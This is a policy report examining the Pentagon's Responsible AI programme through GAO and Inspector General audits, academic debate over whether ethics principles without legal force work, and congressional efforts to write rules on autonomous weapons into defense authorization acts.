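The Responsible AI Working Council, which Kathleen Hicks had set up in 2021, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

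CDAO officials blamed competing work. This included a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide effort on managing AI risks, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*. Both projects are arguably part of Responsible AI, so the staff had not simply abandoned the subject. Their explanation also fits the staffing figures, since such a small office has to drop other work to take on a new toolkit.

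Officials from four components told GAO that during the months-long gap they had run into problems that "would have benefited from collaboration". Officials on the Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior military officer, struggled to coordinate tasks from the 2022 plan. The Air Force was building its own oversight system and had trouble finding out what other components did.

Poor sharing of lessons seems to be a problem across government. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions*, an April 2026 audit of how federal agencies buy AI, found that the agencies GAO spoke to did not regularly collect and share what they had learned. One branch of the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) now plans to gather such lessons from across the department.

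The council still has no charter setting out its duties or how often it meets, and GAO warned that it "is at risk of lapsing again". The law that barred the Defense Innovation Board from meeting without a charter does not apply to a council made up of federal employees, so no comparable rule kept this one from becoming inactive.

The meetings stopped in late 2024, before Trump took office and more than a year before Hegseth's AI strategy, so neither can explain why they stopped. The leaders who had created the programme were already giving responsible AI lower priority than other work.

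### The survey of ten projects

GAO surveyed the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command, Defense Intelligence Agency, National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Between June 12 and August 14, 2025, each answered questions about one AI project. The projects included automatic target recognition and "agentic" AI, which carries out a series of steps by itself.

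| Subject | Answers from the ten components |
|---|---|
| Do any of the project's requirements match the Responsible AI tenets? | Four said that none did |
| Will someone continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment? | Seven said yes; three did not know |
| Has the office identified risks in operational use? | Six said yes; four said no |
| Steps to apply the governance tenet | All ten had taken at least one |
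| Oversight bodies | Nine had set them up in guidance or begun to |
| Oversight activities | Seven had taken steps to set them up in guidance |

GAO cautioned that these results cannot be generalised to the whole department. It chose the components, and one project cannot represent everything the Army or the Navy does with AI. Ten projects is also a very small sample. Even if GAO had picked them at random and received a particular answer for four, the true share across the department could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

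The survey is better evidence that certain problems exist than of how common they are. Officials were describing their own projects to an auditor who reports to Congress, so they had a reason to present the work favourably. This makes the problems they admitted more believable than their assurances that the work was going well.

The four answers about requirements are probably the most serious, since a team could meet every requirement of such a project without following any of the tenets. But the answers may also have a more innocent explanation, since a requirement for accuracy in bad weather serves the "reliable" principle even if nobody on the project has connected it with the tenets.

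The "don't know" answers about monitoring may have been honest, since Czyz told NPR that some projects were at an early stage. But a team that puts off the question may later have no money for monitoring. The Defense Innovation Unit reported in 2022 that military customers rarely budgeted for it, and three years later some project officials still could not say whether their projects would be monitored.

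The department asks its teams to look for risks, so it is not necessarily alarming that six offices found some. The four that had found none may have had harmless projects or may not have looked very hard.

All ten components had done something about governance, and nine had set up oversight bodies or, in some cases, only begun to. That suggests the tenets had reached a good part of the department even though nobody could enforce them. However, the count of nine is based on what the components' guidance provides for, and a body can exist in guidance without meeting, as the Working Council did for months.

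Some components described obstacles they could not remove alone. The Marine Corps respondent wrote that Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, where some of the most dangerous projects are likely to be. The Air Force respondent complained about the lack of transparency around the data, algorithms and other characteristics of companies' proprietary models. The "traceable" principle calls for "transparent and auditable" methods and data sources, which an officer cannot supply if the company keeps them secret. The department could demand them in contract negotiations, but its main demand of AI suppliers in 2026 was the freedom to use their models for any lawful purpose.

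That demand and the rest of Hegseth's strategy came after the survey had closed, so they could not have influenced the answers. GAO updated its descriptions of the projects through March 2026 but did not repeat the survey, so the strategy's effect on such projects is still unknown.

NPR reported in its headline that the guidelines "aren't always followed". This is fair, but the officials had not broken a rule. Czyz said people working on AI at the Pentagon understood that the tenets were important, but Hicks had issued them in a memorandum and "it's not a department instruction". A Pentagon instruction is a standing policy document that sets mandatory requirements for the department's components.

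### What GAO recommended

In October 2026, GAO recommended that the CDAO give the council a charter and address the Responsible AI Division's need for staff. The department agreed to both recommendations by email.

The department had carried out neither recommendation by October 22, a GAO representative told NPR, though eight days was hardly enough time to recruit anyone. The charter should be easy, since it needs little more than a few pages and a signature. The second recommendation, on staffing, is harder to reconcile with what CDAO officials had told the auditors about their vacancies. It also gives the department considerable leeway, because the department could "address" the need by borrowing people from other offices or by deciding that it needs fewer of them.

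GAO's two recommendations address the staffing and meetings needed to finish the 29 tasks, but do not include finishing them. That approach is reasonable if the shortage of staff is the main cause of the delay. If the main cause is that senior leaders now care more about speed, a charter and seven new staff members would help less.

GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out some recommendations GAO had already made. Auditors usually try to persuade the agency first, and GAO had been trying for years on these points.

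### The earlier audits

| Audit | Recommendations | Carried out | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO, March 2022, on AI strategy, inventory and collaboration | 7 | 6 | 1, which the department expects to complete by April 2027 |
| GAO, December 2023, on the AI workforce | 3 | 0 | 3, one of them partly addressed |
| Inspector General, November 2024, on AI strategy and policy | 2 | 1 | 1, as of December 2024 |
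| GAO, October 2026, on Responsible AI | 2 | 0 | 2 |

GAO's 2022 audit found that the Defense Department's nine AI strategies and plans did not fully describe the money and other resources they would need, and that nobody had clearly defined who was responsible for what when components worked together on AI. The audit looks like a success, with six of its seven recommendations closed.

GAO can close a recommendation without much having changed in practice. It had asked for guidance that included performance indicators for AI, and it closed that recommendation because the department had promised indicators in its 2023 strategy and described a process for developing them in its 2024 guidance. Two years later, the CDAO still had no measure for Responsible AI. GAO had also asked for a plan to bring users onto the Joint Common Foundation, a shared platform for developing AI. The department wrote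 a plan, then dropped the platform in favour of alternatives, and GAO counted the recommendation as implemented. This was sensible, since there was no point in bringing people onto an abandoned platform, but a count of closed recommendations doesn't show that the platform was dropped.

Another closed recommendation concerned common terminology, which CSET had also wanted. In September 2023 the CDAO issued a memorandum on which terms components should use. GAO later found that the department's workforce plans still used inconsistent terms for people who work on AI.

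More fundamentally, the 2023 audit found that the Pentagon could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which posts needed AI skills. The vacancies in the Responsible AI Division are easy to count because a memorandum authorised ten posts, but nobody could reliably say how many people with AI skills the rest of the department had or how many more it needed. In August 2024 the department promised to label the relevant jobs in its personnel systems by September 2026 and to finish related work by March 2027, but said it needed more money to carry out the plan fully. By September 2025 it had sent GAO nothing further, and in May 2026 GAO still regarded its recommendations on the AI workforce as open.

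### The Inspector General and the overdue charter

The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office’s ...* (2024) found that the CDAO had operated for more than two years without a charter defining its powers. Hicks had wanted one by June 1, 2022, but it was still a draft in June 2024, as was the instruction that would explain how to apply it.

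Officials blamed the need to consult the whole department and a staff shortage in the office that publishes policy. More than 60 documents still assigned duties to four organisations that had merged into the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) in 2022. The CDAO and the department's chief information officer could not agree on what "digital infrastructure" meant, so each worried that the other was doing part of its job.

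The CDAO disputed some of these findings, saying it had circulated guidance by email for carrying out the 2023 AI strategy. It attributed any failure to get the full benefit of AI to the department's "siloed" structure. The DoD Inspector General refused to adopt that explanation because the evaluation had not gathered evidence for it.

The charter appeared on November 18, 2024, four days after the report. David Edwards, an official in the Inspector General's office, told Federal News Network that the evaluation had helped the department speed up. The timing makes this plausible, though the draft may have been nearly ready anyway. The accompanying instruction was still unfinished that December, so the Inspector General's last recommendation remained open.

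The Defense Department charter *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2024) matters for the AI ethical principles because it is a directive. It makes the CDAO responsible for leading policy on AI assurance, including "the application of DoD's AI Ethical Principles", and cites the 2020 memorandum by date. The principles therefore appear in a second directive, in addition to the one on autonomous weapons. But the charter assigns the duty to one official and requires nothing of project managers. The same official is also responsible for speeding up the adoption of AI and removing "counterproductive barriers" to it.

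The charter lets the CDAO set department policy by issuing instructions, after consulting the rest of the department. The CDAO could use this power to reissue the tenets, now in a memorandum, as an instruction, the kind of document Czyz said they were not. A project that ignored them would then breach standing policy, and an inspector general could report the breach.

This power may change. When the department moved the CDAO in August 2025, it ordered an update of the office's charter. In August 2026, officials told GAO that they were still working on the update and on a separate document about AI roles and responsibilities, and estimated that they would finish by April 2027. Until then, the office that is supposed to apply the principles has a charter written for its old place in the department. Officials could keep or remove the charter's reference to the principles when they update it.

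### Auditing the systems themselves

These auditors relied on documents, interviews and surveys, and none of them tested an AI system. Those methods are normal for checking whether a department is managing a programme properly, but they are a less direct way to find out whether it is using AI ethically.

Suppose two teams build the program that detects lorries in drone video. One fills in every worksheet but tests the program only on clear desert footage. The other keeps poor records but tests it on footage with dust, netting and farm vehicles, and fixes the problems it finds. An auditor who looked only at paperwork would prefer the first team, even though the second team's program would be safer for a civilian driving a farm lorry.

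Missing paperwork is a serious finding because, without records, nobody in the department can tell which teams are following the principles. In 2020 officials promised not to field systems that failed to meet the principles. They cannot reliably keep that promise if project teams have no requirements based on the principles and do not know whether anyone will monitor the system once it is in use. These gaps weaken the department's claim that it follows its principles, but they do not show that any system has caused harm.

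An audit of conduct would need other evidence. GAO's framework for judging how agencies use AI covers design, development, deployment and continuous monitoring. Its four principles are governance, data, performance and monitoring, and the 2026 findings are mostly about governance. To judge performance, an auditor would want test results from realistic conditions and a log of the system's mistakes. A safeguard that has never changed a decision may have little effect, so it would also help to know whether anyone had ever delayed or cancelled a project because of the principles.

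The Inspector General's 2024 evaluation was supposed to cover how the CDAO bought and developed AI products, but the evaluators narrowed it to strategy and policy after finding how much of that work was unfinished. Edwards said that in 2025 his office would work on Replicator, a programme to field large numbers of cheap drones, and on Project Maven, both of which involve systems that people can test.

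Secrecy makes such work difficult. So does the Air Force's problem with proprietary models, because an auditor is unlikely to see more of a model than the customer does. Auditors also have no complete list of systems to choose from. In 2022 GAO found that the Pentagon's AI inventory left out classified activities. The department later produced a plan to improve the inventory, and GAO closed its recommendation on the inventory. But in 2026 CDAO officials said that the figure of 378 use cases was based on the data available to them and that the true number was probably higher.

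## The argument over principles without legal force

When GAO began its review in 2024, scholars had spent six years arguing over whether published AI principles do any good without binding rules behind them. By one count, at least 84 initiatives had published such principles by 2019. In *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines*, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) found that the guidelines converged on transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy, but with substantial disagreement about what these principles mean and how to carry them out. The Pentagon's list overlaps with these five principles but leaves out privacy.

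### Too abstract to decide a case

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, compared AI with medicine, whose ethics also rests on a few broad principles. He argued that these principles work in medicine because doctors share the aim of protecting the patient's health, have a legal duty to the patient, and follow professional norms developed over centuries. Ethics committees and professional societies also turn the principles into everyday practice, and a negligent doctor can lose her licence. AI developers lack most of these supports, so each developer decides what "fair" means. In Mittelstadt's view, agreement on such words hides political disagreement that emerges only when somebody has to apply them.

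Members of the Council for Big Data, Ethics, and Society agreed that rules for data research should depend on how people might use a dataset, but they disagreed over whether the Common Rule should cover most data science.

Principles can also conflict. The Defense Innovation Board accepted that some of its five might override others, depending on the context, but its list does not rank them. Suppose one version of the lorry-finding program finds 95 lorries in every 100 and nobody can explain how, while another finds 85 and shows the analyst what it recognised. The first version better meets the "reliable" principle, and the second better meets the "traceable" principle. *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence* (Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo, 2024) discusses the trade-offs in turning defence principles into guidance. *From AI ethics principles to practices* (Taddeo, Blanchard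 and Thomas, 2024) proposes a "teleological" method of applying them, meaning one guided by purposes. A method can make the choice between the two versions more orderly, but the department still has to give someone the authority to choose.

The best reply to Mittelstadt is that medical principles are just as abstract. He himself noted that they rarely feature explicitly in clinical decisions because hospital policies already incorporate them. On this view, the remedy is to keep the principles and build the missing institutions. Mittelstadt would largely agree, since he proposed independent audits and licences for developers of high-risk systems, perhaps starting with those built for the public sector.

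He also conceded that software used in the public sector may carry an implicit commitment to public service. The armed forces resemble medicine more than a start-up does, since officers belong to an old profession, train in the law of war and can face a court martial. But officers have no equivalent of a patient. Although a commander has legal duties towards civilians near a target, her job is to carry out a mission, and those civilians cannot complain to a licensing board. Much of the software she uses also comes from companies whose managers answer to shareholders.

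Even with these advantages, the Pentagon still lacked a full set of testable requirements for its principles almost three years after adopting them.

### Ethics washing

Other critics worry less about vague principles than about how politicians and companies use them. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, argued that governments unable or unwilling to regulate technology were turning to ethics as the "easy" option. "Ethics-washing" means putting on a show of ethics to avoid binding rules. Wagner credited the term to Chris Marsden, who had used it at a conference in Cambridge that May.

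Wagner described a panel at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team stressed how ethically the company behaved. The company had received 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis, and she blamed the British government for this. Wagner also cited the European Commission, which planned to base voluntary AI guidelines on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and asked why it did not simply enforce the charter. The Commission had hinted at stricter regulation later without saying what would trigger it. Wagner concluded that companies would probably have to violate the guidelines often and publicly before anybody made them binding.

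Rodrigo Ochigame, who had worked in an AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab, extended the charge to the Defense Innovation Board in The Intercept's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019). Ochigame argued that technology companies can accept voluntary principles or mild laws requiring technical adjustments, that they mainly oppose laws that restrict or ban a product, and that talk of "ethical AI" keeps the debate on the options they can accept. The Board, led by former Google head Eric Schmidt, had urged the Pentagon to invest more in AI and to adopt "ethical" systems of the kind Silicon Valley sells. Ochigame also reported that an employee who policed conflicts of interest lost her role with the Board after challenging the Pentagon's closeness to Schmidt and to Amazon's Jeff Bezos.

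The article also casts suspicion on the Council's host, Data & Society. According to The Intercept, a Microsoft grant initially funded the organization, and a Microsoft researcher directed it.

"Ethics washing" combines a claim about motives with a claim about effects, and the evidence for the two differs. The Board clearly had public relations in mind. Ignatius, in *Pentagon seeks to gain trust of computer engineers*, reported that the Board aimed its consultations at engineers who disliked working with the military. The Board said publicly that it wanted to hear from "AI skeptics" and "DoD critics".

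To show that the principles also delayed regulation, a critic would have to identify a rule that officials would otherwise have made. The obvious candidate is a treaty against fully autonomous weapons, which campaigners were demanding. But American diplomats were already defending "appropriate levels" of human judgment at the United Nations in 2016, two years before the Board started work. The principles may have made this existing position easier to defend.

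The charge of trying to keep regulators away fits the Council badly. In 2015 the government proposed dropping even minimal checks on research with public data, and the Council objected to the reasoning behind the proposal, although some members did want most data science outside the Common Rule.

The European Union adopted a binding AI Act in 2024, six years after Wagner's essay, so voluntary guidelines did not prevent legislation there, despite his fears. However, the act exempts AI used exclusively for military purposes, so it does not cover military AI like the Pentagon's.

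Other scholars have warned against using the label "ethics washing" too freely. Taylor and Dencik (2020), in *Constructing Commercial Data Ethics*, interviewed people in industry, activists and scholars, and found that companies differ considerably in how they use ethics. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, accepted that ethics washing was increasing but criticised the habit of dismissing ethics altogether because companies misuse the word.

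Wagner himself thought some ethical commitments were serious, and gave six minimum criteria for recognising them. Neither body meets all six:

| Wagner's criterion | The Council | The Defense Innovation Board |
|---|---|---|
| Early and regular outside participation | Partly: an open call for a wider network, but a membership of scholars | Partly: two public sessions and written comments, but no public speakers before the vote |
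| Independent outside oversight | None over researchers, though it called for new review bodies | None proposed; an office promoting AI would check compliance |
| Openness about why decisions were taken | Reported its split without saying who took which side | Published its reasoning; the department did not explain its edits |
| Stable standards with a justification | Recommendations and research questions instead of standards | Five principles, each with a written explanation |
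| Ethics must not replace rights | Asked the government to make the Common Rule clearer | Presented the principles as additions to existing law |
| Clear relationship to the law | Discussed the Common Rule in detail but could not agree on its scope | Placed the principles within existing law |

The Council and the Defense Department's principles are both weakest on oversight. This is easier to fix than dishonesty would be, because an outside reviewer does not need to establish anyone's motives.

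### Isolated and toothless

Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, went further than Mittelstadt or Wagner. He called AI principles meaningless, for much the same reasons as Mittelstadt, and also isolated and toothless. He considered them isolated because engineers take courses that barely mention ethics and then join companies that largely ignore it, and a code written for one product cannot repair a company's culture. They are toothless, in his view, because there is no penalty for breaking them. His example was an advisory council that Google announced in 2019 to review its AI work, which had no power to veto a project.

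He cited interviews at five companies developing AI. Everyone interviewed called ethics important and said their development work did not take it into account. Five companies is a small sample, but the Council had found a similar disconnect between data science and ethics.

Whether the Pentagon's principles can be enforced depends on which document they appear in, although the wording is the same. A team using the department's voluntary toolkit can ignore them, while under Directive 3000.09 senior officials can refuse to approve an autonomous weapon that does not meet them. Munn is right that the principles do not enforce themselves, but neither does a speed limit without police. His criticism applies fully to the toolkit but only partly to the directive, which officials can enforce but can also waive.

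Munn's most serious charge is that principles are "a dangerous distraction" that takes money and expertise from better work. But the Council's entire grant and a year of the Board's budget together came to less than $1 million, a tiny fraction of the Pentagon's AI spending at the time. Senior officials' attention is scarcer than money, and Munn could argue that the principles took up some of it. He would still have to show that officials would otherwise have given that attention to something better.

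Munn's alternatives include more attention to oppression and inequality, along with narrower technical work such as documenting datasets and auditing systems. One audit method he recommends comes from *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), which proposes that internal auditors check systems against an organisation's declared AI principles before deployment. An organisation that followed his advice to drop principles would need another standard for that audit.

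### An experiment on a code of ethics

Munn also relied on an experiment by McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018). *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* tested the code that the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) intends as a basis for ethical decisions. The researchers recruited 63 students from a third-year software engineering course and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience.

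Each participant imagined having just joined a company as its lead developer. The researchers told 78 of them, chosen at random, that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. They told the other 90 only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards. Everyone then read eleven short dilemmas about matters such as collecting users' data and being honest with customers, and for each one chose between two actions or said they were unsure. Most of the dilemmas were based on posts in a programmers' forum.

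The code made no statistically significant difference to how students or professionals answered any of the eleven dilemmas. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers programmed diesel cars to detect official tests and pollute less during them. Of the 49 professionals who had seen the code, 21 said they would write such software, as did 21 of the 56 who had not. Emerson Murphy-Hill told NC State (2018), his university's news service, that reading the code "did not appear to influence their responses".

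The study is weaker evidence than it looks, mainly because it was small. With about fifty professionals in each group, a gap on a single dilemma had to be about 27 percentage points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The correction for testing eleven dilemmas raises that threshold, so the study would probably have missed the effect of a code that changed one developer's mind in ten. On one question about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals who had seen the code chose the first option, against 50% of the others, and even this gap did not count as significant.

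The comparison group had also heard that the company had strong ethical standards, so the experiment measured what the text of a code adds to that general statement. It did not test what happens when a company says nothing about ethics. Participants said what they would do at an imaginary company, with no manager, deadline or bonus. Munn overstated the result when he wrote that developers "did not alter their established ways of working", because the researchers never observed anyone at work.

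McNamara and colleagues listed several earlier studies in other fields that found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code, and others that found no effect. Mittelstadt cited a review that pooled many such studies. It found no discernible effect from merely having a code, but did find one where organisations had made the code part of their culture and actively enforced it. This is better evidence than a single experiment, and it suggests that principles do very little on their own but are not useless. Nishi and colleagues' 2026 study of conference papers also suggests this, because few authors changed their methods in response to ethical concerns once they no longer needed the reviewers' approval.

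After the experiment, 19 students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal by name, and none of them had agreed to write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. The researchers did not assign knowledge of the scandal at random, so the students who recognised it may have been more careful to begin with. The result still gives some support to the Council's recommendation to teach with true stories.

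### What principles can do

Defenders of principles mostly accept that somebody also has to make and enforce rules. They claim that principles serve several purposes that rules serve badly, or cannot serve until the rules are written.

One purpose of principles without legal force is to give people from different fields a common vocabulary. *From What to How* (2019), a review of tools for putting AI ethics into practice, argues that designing AI together would be harder without the framework that principles provide, though it acknowledges a large gap between principles and practice. The 2023 declaration on military AI repeats the Pentagon's phrase about unintended bias, but the governments that endorsed the declaration may not all mean the same thing by it, given what Jobin and her colleagues found.

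Another argument for principles without legal force is that they can change a profession's culture. Doctors once assumed they knew best, but most now accept that patients should decide about their own treatment. A law can require a surgeon to get a signature on a consent form, but a surgeon who believes in the patient's right to decide will also make sure the patient understands the form. Rules cannot anticipate every situation, and people follow them more willingly when they already share the values behind them. If so, principles are useful even to a regulator who cares only about enforcement.

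The Pentagon's experience gives this argument some support. GAO found that people working on AI there understood the tenets were important, though the requirements for their projects did not always reflect this. Culture also depends on leaders. After staff had spent five years hearing about Responsible AI, Secretary Hegseth issued a strategy that gave the phrase a different meaning. Some of those staff will have kept their habits, but newcomers will learn different ones.

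Principles can also serve as a first draft of later rules, as the *Belmont Report* did. This is the best argument for the Pentagon's principles. The principles that Mark Esper adopted by memorandum in 2020 became part of the weapons directive in 2023, and the CDAO's 2024 charter made that office responsible for applying them. Without an agreed text, the officials revising the directive would have had to negotiate one, with every service defending its own weapons.

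Principles without legal force are also faster to adopt. Esper adopted the Pentagon's less than four months after the Board's vote and nineteen months after the request for them, while the revision of the Common Rule took five and a half years from the first call for ideas to the final text. Broad principles also need revision less often. The Pentagon reprinted the same five in January 2023, weeks after ChatGPT had made generative AI famous, without needing to amend them. But they gave no specific guidance about chatbots, and a later Secretary could drop them even faster than Esper adopted them.

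Finally, principles give people a standard to hold an organisation to. An engineer who thinks a test is inadequate can cite a principle her own department has signed, which is safer than offering a personal opinion. It is hard to know how often this happens, because quiet objections in meetings leave little record. Auditors' use of principles is better documented. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* describes declared principles as a "North Star" for evaluation where no formal, universal standard exists. GAO was able to report that projects fell short of the Responsible AI tenets because the Defense Department had published them. If the department had made no promises about AI, the projects might have been just as careless, but Congress would have had less basis for questioning them.

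### Whether the law is enough

Some people object to the principles because they think the armed forces already have enough limits. The armed forces must follow the Constitution, Title 10 of the U.S. Code and the law of war, which rests on military necessity, humanity, proportionality, distinction and honour. Lawyers review new weapons, and commanders can punish people who break the rules. In their view, an ethical principle either repeats the law and is unnecessary, or forbids something lawful, which raises the fair question of who gave the people who wrote it the right to do so.

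The Defense Innovation Board partly agreed. It wrote that its principles came from existing ethical and legal commitments, and that it had not designed them to "restrict the Department's capabilities". That reassured generals but made the project harder to defend, since a reader might wonder what purpose the principles serve if they restrict nothing.

The Board answered partly by pointing to gaps in the law, noting that the law of war does not apply to every situation in which the department might use AI. For example, it does not cover a program that ranks staff for promotion. Even in combat, the law deals mostly with what commanders may do and much less with how engineers should build software. It forbids deliberate attacks on civilians, but it does not specify how many farm lorries a test dataset should include. A mistake about a farm lorry would begin in the engineering, which the "reliable"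 and "traceable" principles address.

The Board also argued that ethics had military value. Soldiers need to trust a system before they will use it, and other countries' armed forces were still deciding how to use AI, so American practice might influence them. The Board thought a military advantage gained by sacrificing democratic values would be "self-defeating".

Officials stated the opposing view more sharply in 2026. Hegseth's strategy made lawfulness the only limit that AI suppliers could write into their contracts, and in the dispute with Anthropic the government argued that elected leaders, not companies, should decide how the military uses AI. This is a strong argument against letting a supplier set policy, but a much weaker one against the five principles. The Board left the decision to the department, and Esper, a Senate-confirmed civilian, was exercising civilian control when he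 chose to adopt the principles as limits on his own department.

Hegseth also argued that delay is dangerous. The Board had started with a similar fear, quoting Lieutenant General Shanahan's worry about facing an enemy whose whole force used AI when America's did not. But it thought that care and military strength could go together, and offered as proof the Navy's nuclear-powered ships, which had traveled more than 162 million miles, over some 6,900 reactor-years, without an accident or a release of radioactivity that harmed people or marine life.

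The Board credited this record to a culture of safety and precision. The example supports the critics of voluntary principles at least as much as it supports the Board's case. Congress has written the responsibilities of the Navy's reactor programme director into statute, so the programme's engineers have never had to rely on culture alone.

Leaving ethical limits to elected officials could mean relying on either the President or Congress. A President can act alone, as Joe Biden did in 2024 when he approved a list of forbidden uses of AI in national security. Donald Trump, who also had a democratic mandate, rescinded the list in 2026, about twenty months later. A statute would take longer to pass, but the next President could not repeal it alone.

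## Attempts in Congress to write the principles into law

Congress began legislating on the ethics of military AI within a year of Esper adopting the five principles, mainly through the annual defense authorization acts. Until 2026, most of the provisions in this legislation required the Defense Department to study an issue or report on it, and let the department decide what to do next.

### What is already law

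The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2021 gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days to assess whether the department had the ability, resources and expertise to ensure that the AI it bought was ethically and responsibly developed. He then had to brief Congress. The department could keep buying AI even if he reported that it lacked the expertise.

Later acts deal with Directive 3000.09. The 2024 act requires the Secretary to notify the defense committees of any change to the directive, and explain it, within 30 days. The update that President Trump ordered in June 2026 would trigger this duty as soon as Hegseth issued it, so the committees should learn of it even if it isn't made public. The 2025 act requires yearly reports, through 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons that the department has approved and deployed. Lawmakers could learn from these reports whether any weapon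 has ever gone through the senior review, which officials have said very little about in public.

The 2026 act added a duty to notify Congress of waivers under the directive. A lawyer could argue that this duty does not cover waivers from Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board, because the board gets its power from his AI strategy rather than from the directive.

The 2025 act includes a statement of policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that a human being must act to carry out a President's decision to use nuclear weapons. Congress uses a statement of policy to tell officials what it wants without forbidding anything, so the statement is weaker than the ban in President Biden's 2024 Framework. But it has outlasted that ban, which Trump rescinded in 2026.

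Trump signed the 2026 act on December 18, 2025, three weeks before Hegseth issued his strategy. AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* calls it the most comprehensive defense authorization act for AI so far. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, the department must develop guidelines for buying new AI models and a standard framework for assessing the ones it uses. A common test would make the "reliable" principle more specific. Hegseth cannot cancel the requirement to write the framework, but his department will decide most of what goes into it.

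None of these duties carries its own penalty. If the department ignores one, the committees can summon officials or cut money from the next year's act. Congress can also act more directly. Field (2026) noted in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* that the Senate's latest bill restricts some officials' travel until they meet set objectives. Congress could do the same to officials whose report on autonomous weapons is late.

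### The Senate committee's rules for 2027

On June 10, 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version of the 2027 act, which went further by proposing rules for autonomous weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee emphasised human judgment and responsibility but also urged the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the bill would also create a combatant command for autonomous systems.

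| Principle of 2020 | Nearest rule in the committee's bill | What the bill would add |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible (judgment and care) | Personnel must "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", and systems must let commanders and operators "exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force" | A duty that covers the design of a system as well as its use |
| Equitable (unintended bias) | No direct counterpart among the main rules | Nothing |
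| Traceable (auditable methods) | Records of "target selection data and logic", and adequate monitoring data for the people in control | A particular record that an investigator can ask for |
| Reliable (defined uses and testing) | Systems must work "as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries" and be "sufficiently robust to minimize failures" | A named testing office to check this |
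| Governable (ability to deactivate) | Supervision by human operators, methods for intervention or termination, and fail-safe mechanisms for manual control | Control by a person, which the 2020 text does not specify |

Much of this wording comes from Directive 3000.09, and the bill would write the directive's senior review into law. The main addition is a list of required features, which makes the term "appropriate" more specific than it had been since 2012. In the earlier example of a commander who releases a hundred drones against any radar in a valley, an inspector could check whether she could supervise the drones and call them off, and whether each drone recorded why it chose its target, but still could not determine whether two hours was too long to let them search for targets.

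The armed forces already use weapons that nobody can recall, which is partly why the Defense Innovation Board had decided against a universal off switch. If lawyers read the rule on termination strictly, the department might have to redesign some autonomous weapons of this kind. If they accept a timer that ends the attack automatically, complying would cost much less, but the commander would have less control.

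The bill would also prohibit the use of AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. The ban is much firmer than the 2025 statement of policy, but it leaves out nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand wanted to cover in a separate bill. A model could therefore still help choose the targets for a strike that a President ordered.

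Another section would set up a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This would be a considerable improvement on the documents and interviews that GAO's auditors had to rely on. The testing office, that of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, may be less help than the bill implies, because the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut its funding by two-thirds.

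### Senator Kelly's provision and the other Democratic bills

*Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) credits the human-responsibility provision to Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat and former Navy combat pilot. The Arms Control Association traces most of the committee's language to a bill that two other Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, introduced on June 8. It says the committee also took substantial portions from a bill by Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam, so the two accounts are compatible.

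The Republican majority accepted the Coons-Reed text into its draft of the act. The committee then approved the act by 18 votes to 9. Kelly voted against it because he objected to its $1.15 trillion cost and to Trump's conduct of the war with Iran, which had begun in February.

O'Shaughnessy and Oyer wrote that Kelly's provision would "effectively override" Trump's June memorandum by blocking the removal of humans from the kill chain. The provision would limit how far Hegseth could weaken the directive in his update. But neither the directive nor the bill requires a person to approve each strike. A commander can bear ultimate responsibility for an attack in which the weapons selected every target, provided she decided to launch them and could intervene.

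The committee's text is also less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic senators' proposals. The bill therefore deals in more detail with autonomous weapons than with surveillance, the other use of Claude that Anthropic refused.

### Who could waive the rules

The directive now lets the Deputy Secretary waive the senior review for "urgent military need". Once the review is in a statute, officials can waive it only on terms that Congress sets. The Deputy Secretary will keep much the same discretion if the final act copies the directive's exception. Otherwise, officials who want an exception will have to ask Congress for one.

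Either way, the Barrier Removal Board would lose its authority over these rules, because Hegseth gave it power only over "non-statutory requirements". Trump could not remove the rules by memorandum either. He could object that detailed rules on fighting intrude on his role as commander in chief, but the Constitution also gives Congress the power to make rules for the armed forces.

### The House bill and the position in December 2026

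Field found the House bill friendlier to industry on defence technology than the Senate's, which was sometimes more rigid. One section in a subcommittee draft from the House Armed Services Committee would create a central list of places where the department can test weapons, including private and university facilities, and would authorise regional testing hubs. This could shorten the wait for a test, but the section does not set out what an autonomous weapon must do to pass. Both chambers must approve identical text, so the Senate committee's rules will become law only if the House also accepts them.

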